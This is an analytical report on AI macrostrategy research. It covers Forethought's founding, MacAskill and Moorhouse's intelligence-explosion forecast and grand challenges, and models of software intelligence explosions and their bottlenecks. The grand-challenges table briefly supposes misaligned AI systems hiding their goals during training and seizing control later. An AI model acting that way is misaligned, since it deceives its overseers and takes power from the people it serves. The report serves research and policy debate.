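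80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* estimates that "probably only dozens" of dedicated researchers work on macrostrategy relevant to AI. MacAskill never said that alignment, by contrast, had enough people, and his argument does not depend on that. In *New interview with Will MacAskill* (2025), he called loss of control to AI "a big risk" and said he was glad that others worked on it, but he did not think it was the vast majority of the problem.

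Tractability is the weakest part of the case. In the same 2024 plan, MacAskill conceded that it was hard to know "what good research looks like" in this field, so it is hard to predict how quickly an extra researcher would make progress. 80,000 Hours similarly objects that macrostrategy researchers often theorise about AI systems and political conditions that do not exist yet, and so struggle to check their conclusions. It still recommends the work as part of a varied set of preparations, because nobody knows which risks will prove most urgent.

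MacAskill also thought the new questions suited him, because a background in ethics and philosophy helps with confusing, big-picture research. The *Memo on some neglected topics* offers some support for this view. People with very different moral views can agree on much of what matters in alignment but are more likely to disagree about how much to care about digital minds, so philosophers have more to contribute there. This is a sensible reason for a philosopher to choose the field, but it also gives philosophers a motive to overrate the field's importance.

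The loss of the older institutes is a less convincing explanation. Forethought tells potential donors that FHI, GPI and the Worldview Investigations team "no longer exist" and that it hopes to build an institution inspired by them. That is a good reason to fund Forethought now, but the dates don't support it as the original reason for founding Forethought. MacAskill published his plan before FHI closed, and GPI stayed open for about a year after Forethought began. The launch announcement mentions FHI and the Worldview Investigations team only as inspirations. FHI's long decline may still have mattered, since it could hardly have taken in a new team during a hiring freeze, but none of the founders has said so.

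The founders also believed that this kind of research could have a large influence. MacAskill attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he thought the ideas were too fanciful to have much effect. He later decided he had been wrong, and hoped that work on other problems could have similar success. Forethought says its prospects are better than those of the early AI risk researchers, because people in the US government, AI companies and regulators are already interested in such ideas and can act on them.

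There is clearly some network of specialists who can act on the field's ideas, since several researchers have moved from the field into AI companies. How much they will do is harder to predict, and the early successes are a biased sample, because people remember Bostrom's seminars and forget the ones that led nowhere. The network best explains why Forethought publishes on the web. These specialists will read a web page, and waiting years for a journal makes little sense if automation could arrive in two.

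Faster progress and the neglect of other problems are therefore the best-supported reasons. MacAskill gave both in early 2024, before there was an organisation to raise money for.

### The Macrostrategy Research Initiative

Nick Bostrom left FHI for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which was already a registered company when Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew FHI's remaining contracts. Somebody was therefore probably preparing for work outside the university, although Bostrom has not publicly explained the timing. The company's director, Toby Newberry, had spent several years at FHI and GPI and gave his occupation as chief of staff.

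Much less is known about the Initiative than about Forethought. Bostrom's *Media resources and contact information* page mentions no colleagues, funders or research programme. It says that some of his recent work is about the ethics of digital minds and that he is writing a book on an undisclosed topic. 80,000 Hours omits the Initiative from its list of organisations where people might do macrostrategy research, and names Bostrom among independent researchers.

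On this evidence, the Initiative is mainly a base for Bostrom's own work. It preserves the freedom he tried to create at FHI, but without the large group of colleagues he had there. Forethought has done more to rebuild that group, though its subject is narrower than FHI's.

### Questions at the launch

Readers of the launch announcement on the EA Forum raised several concerns. One asked why Forethought did not name its two donors, given how common conflicts of interest are in AI, and received no reply in the discussion. Forethought studies who might gain too much power from AI, so a donor with a large stake in an AI company could have an interest in Forethought's conclusions. Wealthy people often give anonymously for innocent reasons, but readers could not rule out such a conflict without knowing who the donors were.

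Another reader asked how Donald Trump's return to office affected the team's thinking about a race to build AGI. The reader thought people still assumed the United States was a dependable liberal democracy, despite recent actions that cast doubt on this. The team didn't answer that question either, although it matters a great deal for a group that wants to prevent dictatorship. If the leading country's institutions are weakening, helping it win a race could make a seizure of power more likely. Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups, which began to appear the following month, at least addressed the general danger.

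A reader started a debate by asking whether Forethought would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and government, without any system seizing control. A member of the team replied that this was "definitely in scope", and that Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper that popularised the idea, had spoken at one of their seminars. Davidson and Moorhouse were "pretty worried" about such scenarios.

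The person replying was less convinced, for three reasons. People would probably foresee and prevent the worst versions, especially with help from advanced AI. The more likely versions might be "alien" rather than bad. And where the outcome would be bad, changing course seemed particularly hard.

The reader answered that foresight would not be enough, because gradual disempowerment results from social dilemmas, in which each person's sensible choice leads to an outcome that nobody wants. Even if every company can see that replacing its managers with AI will eventually leave people with little control over the economy, a company that keeps its human managers may lose to one that replaces them. The reader also thought that it may take more research to tell whether a problem that looks intractable really is.

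The point about social dilemmas is strong, and the original reply had partly anticipated it. Its author thought that taking gradual disempowerment more seriously strengthened the case for building AGI in a single project, perhaps run by several countries, instead of in competing companies and states. A single project would remove some of the competition that makes foresight useless, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the dangers Forethought was founded to study. The author was "really unsure" which consideration mattered more, and in autumn 2025 MacAskill still listed gradual disempowerment as a subject on which his colleagues disagreed.

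## The case for preparing for more than misaligned AI, March 2025

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which many people who expect superintelligence hold. On this view, everything depends on whether the first superintelligent systems are aligned, because misaligned systems will take control regardless of any other preparation, while people can ask aligned ones to solve every other problem.

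MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that an AI takeover is a serious and neglected danger, but they deny that aligned superintelligence would arrive in time to deal with everything else. In their notes, they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes as sources for the view they reject, and acknowledge that AI governance researchers had already looked beyond misalignment.

They forecast a century's progress in a decade and argue that some of the resulting decisions will arise, or become almost impossible to reverse, before superintelligence can help with them.

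### How AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many remote human researchers would be needed to make the same contribution, and they identify two trends that increase it.

One trend is that models are becoming more efficient to run. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount, so the price had fallen roughly tenfold a year. The other trend is that the stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two trends give 25-fold growth a year, so a company that could run 1,000 AI researchers one year could run 25,000 equally able ones the next.

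This estimate is cautious in one respect, since it assumes companies use every gain to run more copies rather than smarter ones. It also leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that those add another threefold gain a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so the ratio is closer to 80.

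Growth this fast matters only once AI does a substantial share of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that AI systems would collectively be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, probably within two decades and possibly well within one. They noted that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen to about four months. If companies began with the AI equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers and this AI workforce grew 25-fold a year, it would outnumber the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months.

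### What a decade of growth adds up to

These rates can't last, because the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before electricity and other inputs run short. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore estimated total growth over ten years in four scenarios. Two start in 2025, one with and one without a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software. The other two start when AI reaches parity.

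| Growth over ten years | From 2025, no loop | From 2025, with loop | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per training run | 10,000 | 10,000 | None | 1,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10,000 | 10⁷ |
| Hardware for running models | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI research effort | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

The paper's main text contains two slips. It gives 10¹⁶ for growth with a loop instead of the correct 10¹⁷, which appears in the paper's table, because MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied a 10⁷-fold increase in effective training compute by a million and wrote 10¹² instead of 10¹³. One passage also describes the conservative case as a ten-billion-fold increase, although its factors multiply to ten million. Neither slip affects their conclusion, which would hold with far less growth than even the smallest of these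 numbers.

The argument is weaker where it multiplies the three factors together, because this treats a model with ten times the effective training compute as equivalent to ten times as many researchers. That is reasonable if the gain means existing abilities take less compute to run, but nobody knows how much extra research a smarter model does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds that the loop would sustain itself at roughly even, but their case does not depend on it doing so.

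### From research effort to a century of progress

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries tend to come first and researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth and found that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade.

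A simplified calculation shows why the number is in the hundreds. At 4% a year, human research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and that growth keeps progress steady as discoveries get harder. To make the same discoveries in a tenth of the time, researchers would need at least ten times that 50-fold increase, or at least 500-fold in all. Duplicated work pushes the total higher. The ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario is still far above that total, and in the paper's model it produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

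For this to happen, AI has to reach parity and then keep improving for years, companies have to devote a good share of it to research, and governments must not agree to slow down. Thinking also has to make up for a shortage of experiments, which is the most doubtful condition. If doctors must follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, a million AI researchers cannot find out in six months. AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale, since faster engineers still have to wait for computing time (O'Shei 2026, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*).

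MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for this by raising the required growth from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The extra factor of ten is a guess, but they gave several arguments for it. AI researchers could design each experiment with great care, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. Overall progress also depends on the average across all fields, so it could be fast even if medicine lagged behind mathematics and computer science.

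The argument about averages is correct, but it makes "a century of progress" less informative. Antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons all required people to build and test physical things. A decade that produced several centuries' worth of mathematics but little new medicine would be remarkable, but it would not resemble the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed.

How much experiments slow progress depends on how well extra thought can substitute for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If all science worked this way, with laboratories in place of computing power, a ten-million-fold increase in labour alone would have the same effect as a 7,000-fold increase in both labour and laboratories, well above the 600-fold requirement. But if each discovery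 needed a fixed number of experiments, extra labour would achieve nothing once every laboratory was busy.

Real fields lie between these extremes. The forecast is therefore plausible for work that relies on reasoning, software and simulation, but much less certain for medicine or particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected differences between fields, but still thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not.

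### How later evidence changes the inputs

The paper assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability threefold each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated sixfold. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, then fitted the equation

ability = *k* × log(training computation) + *b*

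Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave a *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Better algorithms accounted for a little over half of the yearly improvement in the best models.

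The estimate is rough because Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models from which to calculate *k*, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They also tested finished models, so the sixfold figure includes improvements that developers made after the main training run. MacAskill and Moorhouse counted those separately, as another threefold improvement, so the sixfold figure should be compared with their combined figure of ninefold. Ho and colleagues' results therefore broadly support the paper's inputs but do not show that it underestimated algorithmic progress.

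A different method gives a lower number. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Tests on small models probably understate the gains, because many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

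The assumption about training runs has proved less accurate. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that the computation used to train leading models would grow 4.5-fold a year, and they estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On that trend, leading models would take about 2 × 10²⁷ by March 2026. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, which is less than five times as much as GPT-4. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* notes that the largest may have taken more, because Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models.

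The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said much of AI's recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He expected progress to accelerate as AI did more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much.

Companies are still buying far more hardware, but they also need it to run models and test ideas. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Spending is an imperfect measure of how many calculations a company can do, but these rates don't suggest that the paper's figure of 2.5-fold growth in hardware was too high.

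There are also signs of a recent acceleration. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The data come from one company, which measured the loss on its own computer code. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

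The paper's overall growth rate still looks reasonable, but more of the growth now seems to come from algorithms and less from giant training runs. The forecast therefore depends less on electricity supply and more on people or AIs continuing to find better methods.

### The grand challenges

Fast progress is hard to manage because people do not speed up with their technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

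The paper's grand challenges cover most of what could go wrong, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to start work on each before superintelligence arrives.

| Grand challenge | Example | Why start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems hide their goals during training and seize control later | It may arise early |
| Destructive technologies | Terrorists engineer a pathogen, or an army builds swarms of insect-sized drones | It may arise early |
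| Concentration of power | A ruler with automated soldiers no longer needs human supporters | It may arise early, and chances to prevent it may disappear |
| Lock-in of values | A regime gives its officials' jobs to AI systems that never change their views | Chances to prevent it may disappear |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer | Early laws may last |
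| Space | One country takes most of the Solar System's resources | Early rules may last |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety checks outgrow careful ones | Agreement may become harder |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can use AI to argue for a falsehood as well as the best lobbyists | It may arise early |

They also count abundance as a challenge, because an intelligence explosion could make everyone much richer or leave nearly all the gains with a few owners. They expect developments that nobody has imagined yet, which could outnumber the ones they list.

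### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

A sceptic could accept the forecast and still think people should work only on alignment for now, since much better AI advisers will soon be available to help with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. If AI will soon be far better at finding new drugs, an extra year of searching by hand helps patients only until that AI arrives. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology for later, although they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

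Other problems would come too soon for superintelligence to solve. AI that can spread persuasive falsehoods may arrive before AI that can help society resist them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power because the group would control it. The "all or nothing" view is therefore incomplete, because an aligned system might solve problems only for the people who control it.

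Some opportunities also close early because precedents last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build once AI makes drone armies cheap. A superintelligent adviser might later design a better rule, but countries that had already built the drones would have less reason to accept it.

Even good advice takes time to act on. AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to negotiate and ratify it. Voters usually wait years to replace a president, and company boards can take months to replace a chief executive, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may remain in charge throughout. A similar delay occurred during the pandemic, when US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results, possibly because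 the law required 15 days' notice.

The most original part of the argument concerns agreements that people will accept only while they don't know who will win. For example, suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as all of them. Country A has an 80% chance of winning all of the resources, and country B has a 20% chance.

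Without a deal, A's prospects are worth 0.8 and B's are worth 0.2. A would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 0.8², or 64%, and B would prefer any above 0.2², or 4%. Both gain from any deal that gives A between 64% and 96%. Once A has won, though, it has no reason to accept less than everything.

The example depends on extra resources becoming less valuable as a country gets more of them. If each country valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity, A would insist on 80% and B on 20%, and neither could gain from a deal. The countries also need a way to bind themselves, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible commitments would be very hard to make, and hope that AI could help countries verify and enforce them. The argument is a reason for countries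 to look for agreements, but until somebody shows how AI could do this, they cannot be very confident that the agreements would hold.

Early work can also affect how superintelligence helps people. Officials can remove rules that would stop them from using it, researchers can prepare data and questions for it, and developers can decide whether it should flatter politicians or challenge them. Governments can influence whether few or many people have access to it. These preparations make sense even for someone who wants to leave every other decision to AI.

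### An example: property rights in space

Space seems an ideal problem to postpone, because large-scale industry there is still far off and superintelligent advisers may well exist before anyone can build it.

The first country or company to build large-scale industry in space could gain an enormous advantage. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could become far larger than industry on the ground. The leader could take the best sites without attacking anyone and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely.

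The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but governments disagree about who owns the materials a company extracts there. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The new rules may therefore still apply when robots can build factories on asteroids. Countries are also negotiating while several of them could plausibly lead, which makes sharing easier to accept.

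Governments could agree to ban settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or unless the probes have wide approval. That would leave the harder question of who should own the galaxy to people who will have better advice.

A powerful country might ignore such a rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a clear breach of international law would make others more likely to intervene while they still could, but this works only if the others notice in time and are strong enough to act. Durable precedents can also preserve bad rules. If governments agreed in 2027 that whoever reaches an asteroid first may keep it, the agreement could encourage the race they should prevent. Early agreements are safer when they postpone irreversible claims than when they hand out property.

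### What the paper recommends, and objections to preparing now

Since nobody can predict every challenge, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend measures that would improve decisions of many kinds:

- Developers should build AI tools for forecasting, checking arguments and negotiating before an explosion begins.
- Governments should let civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best available models.
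- AI companies should work out how their systems ought to behave in rare emergencies, such as when a president gives an order that may violate the constitution.
- Countries should agree on a sign that the explosion has started, for example that AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.
- Machine-learning researchers should consider forming a union that refuses to work for irresponsible employers, while companies still need their labour.
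- Lawyers and philosophers should start work on rights for digital minds and on rules for space.

They also suggest ways to slow the explosion. A leading country could get far enough ahead to proceed cautiously, or governments could require safety tests before companies release new models. Developers could also speed up algorithmic progress now, leaving less room for a sudden jump later.

A month after the paper appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for expecting slower change. They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to turn new methods into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric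 motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals, power stations or whole economies will change as fast as AI models do. It applies less to AI research. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory immediately, without persuading customers or waiting for other industries to adapt, and METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress suggests that this already makes a difference. Some dangers also require only one user. A group that wants to build a biological weapon does not have to wait for the rest of society to adopt AI, although it would still need materials, equipment and time.

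Several recommendations are worthwhile whether the transition is slow or fast. Civil servants will benefit from good AI tools either way, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make society more resilient. Rules for settling other stars can wait if change is slow. Deliberately speeding up algorithmic progress is the hardest recommendation to defend, because it brings the danger closer and leaves less time for every other preparation.

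Another objection is that preparation is premature even if an explosion is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. A committee that met that year to plan for new weapons would have known nothing about nuclear fission. People today may be equally ignorant of what matters most, so detailed plans could be useless or commit their successors to mistakes.

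The best reply is to choose preparations that do not depend on detailed predictions. A government that can get good advice and act on it quickly will be better able to handle a surprise. Preparing for an unlikely event can also be worthwhile, just as people insure their houses against fires they do not expect, but only if the preparations would help when the event happens. This reasoning supports flexible institutions and temporary agreements more strongly than it supports a full legal code for digital minds.

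The "all or nothing" view is partly right, because most of these preparations are wasted if misaligned AI takes over. A 20% chance of takeover would reduce their expected value by about a fifth, which leaves a strong case for them. A 90% chance would reduce it by nine-tenths, and alignment should then get most of the available effort unless extra work on it would achieve almost nothing. How many people should work on these other problems therefore depends on the risk of takeover, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not try to estimate in their paper.

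## How fast automated AI research could accelerate, models and measurements from 2025 to 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it about as likely as not that AI could keep accelerating its own software progress. In the same month, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a detailed case for this possibility, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. If progress still accelerated, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. They hold chips constant because sceptics often argue that factories could not supply better hardware fast enough for an explosion.

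### How one number separates an explosion from a fizzle

Eth and Davidson start by imagining a company with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two, three and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing.

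If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so however many doublings there are, they take no more than eight months in total.

Discoveries get harder in both cases. Progress accelerates if the difficulty less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

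Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research ever done in the field. Software performance doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when those researchers become more capable by an equivalent amount.

In the simplest version of the model, software performance *S* equals cumulative input *I* to the power *r*, and the speed of research equals *S*. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

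1. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one.
3. The AI workforce does research twice as fast as it did during the last doubling, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

The table shows the results of this formula for several values of *r*, assuming that the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration.

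| *r* | New research per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3 months |

Software progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson thought was roughly comparable to the total pace of AI progress in 2025, including gains from more and better chips.

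The simple model keeps *r* constant, although *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that the chips allow. It also leaves out the duplicated effort when many researchers work at once, the computing power they need for experiments, and the months it takes to train a new model. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, it includes no estimate of how many extra copies a smarter researcher is worth.

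### Why the estimates of r settle little

People can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research has accumulated. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and cumulative research doubles every 12.6 months, *r* is 12.6 ÷ 9, or 1.4. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, made more careful estimates for several fields, and Eth and Davidson added a very rough one for algorithms in general.

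| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Why it may not apply to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | It measures the cost of training models, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | It measures how much data training needs, not how much computation |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning, the basis of current AI |
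| Linear programming | 1.1 | The programs rarely use deep learning |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | The programs rarely use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | It relies on crude counts of US programmers and graduates |

The computer vision estimate is the most relevant, and its range includes both outcomes. It also measures research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject, which would be misleading if the average researcher's productivity changed.

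Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the estimates miss. They thought improvements made after the main training run might double *r*, and new abilities might double it again, which gave a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because the historical researchers had a growing supply of chips and the automated ones would not. As the table of doubling times shows, a thousandfold improvement would take 85 years at the low end of this range and three months at the high end. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming chips stay fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

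Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even these data are less reliable than most people realise. Their central estimate for language models, based on counting papers, was above 1. But language researchers borrow ideas from other fields, including computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind language models.

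They also tried a method that does not rely on papers. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, *r* is about 0.95. This estimate could be too low, because OpenAI's staff also used academic research, which probably grew more slowly.

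The larger problem is that this calculation assumes researchers and computing grow together, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only the number of researchers grows. If researchers account for a third of research input, only a third of the effect remains, which reduces *r* to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill found that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1.

However, plausible changes to two inputs would turn their conclusion from a clear fizzle into a borderline case. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the corrected *r* rises to about 0.5. If labour also accounts for 55% of research input, as in Tadepalli's model, *r* rises to about 0.94, almost at the threshold.

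Davidson and Houlden (2025) later simulated the loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using three uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the value of *r*, and how far the first such systems are from the limits of software. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

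These forecasts are rough, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers. But the two extra inputs matter because a large initial speed-up could produce several years of progress in one year even if *r* were below 1, while an explosion with a high *r* could end quickly if software were already near its limits.

### Whether better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

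Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that more thinking by researchers can always replace some computing power. If it can't, an explosion is less likely, because extra AI researchers would only wait for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between labour and computing is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. Davidson's note quotes Epoch's analysts, who pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Manufacturing is a loose comparison, because an AI researcher can often redesign an experiment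 to use fewer chips, while an assembly-line worker usually can't reduce the equipment needed in a similar way.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that would suggest that such replacement is possible. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be plausible.

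They then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models. A test that was informative about a small model in 2016 may reveal little about one trained with a million times as much computation. When they replaced each company's total research computing with the number of experiments it could run near the size of a leading model, the elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

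The result near zero is weak evidence for a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant at every company in every year and probably pushes the estimate towards zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

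The higher estimate is also uncertain. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently. Whitfill has also pointed out that the elasticity might fall as AI labour grows, so an explosion could start but not last.

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. This experiment would be far more informative than another analysis of the same company records, but only a few companies could afford to run it at the scale of a leading model.

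### Whether AI would run out of useful data

AI companies have improved their models partly by training them on more and better data. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that a software intelligence explosion would not need ever more data, because better software achieves the same abilities with less computation and less data. He takes two other problems more seriously.

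One is the quality of the examples AI learns from. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for training its systems. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any person can. Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but producing these examples would take more computing power.

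The other problem is what he calls the "paradigm tax". AI systems understand the Transformer, the design behind current language models, partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist. A system that matches human researchers at using today's methods could fall behind them when it has to use its own inventions.

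Davidson expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If they make every doubling take 50% longer, each one is still shorter than the last whenever *r* is above 1. This is correct if the problems lengthen every doubling by the same factor. But when *r* is 1.2, each doubling would otherwise take only about 11% less time than the last, so the acceleration would stop if that factor grew by about 12% with every doubling. Nobody knows whether producing better-than-human data gets steadily harder in this way.

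Davidson gives more weight to the problem that some algorithms work well only in larger training runs, which he classes as a shortage of computing. If software would have improved only half as fast had training runs not grown, the estimate of *r* would halve, and he accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. For example, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last.

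The EA Forum essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the data AI would need to practise most jobs do not exist. It adds that automated researchers could not invent the data, because they could not judge success at tasks they do not yet understand.

Davidson replies that a learning method transfers to new subjects much better than a trained model. The method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, produced systems that mastered both chess and Go, although a system trained only on chess plays Go badly. He expects automated researchers to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, which would let companies collect enough data for most jobs in a few months. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that he thinks this will probably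 happen quickly, since human learning shows it is possible.

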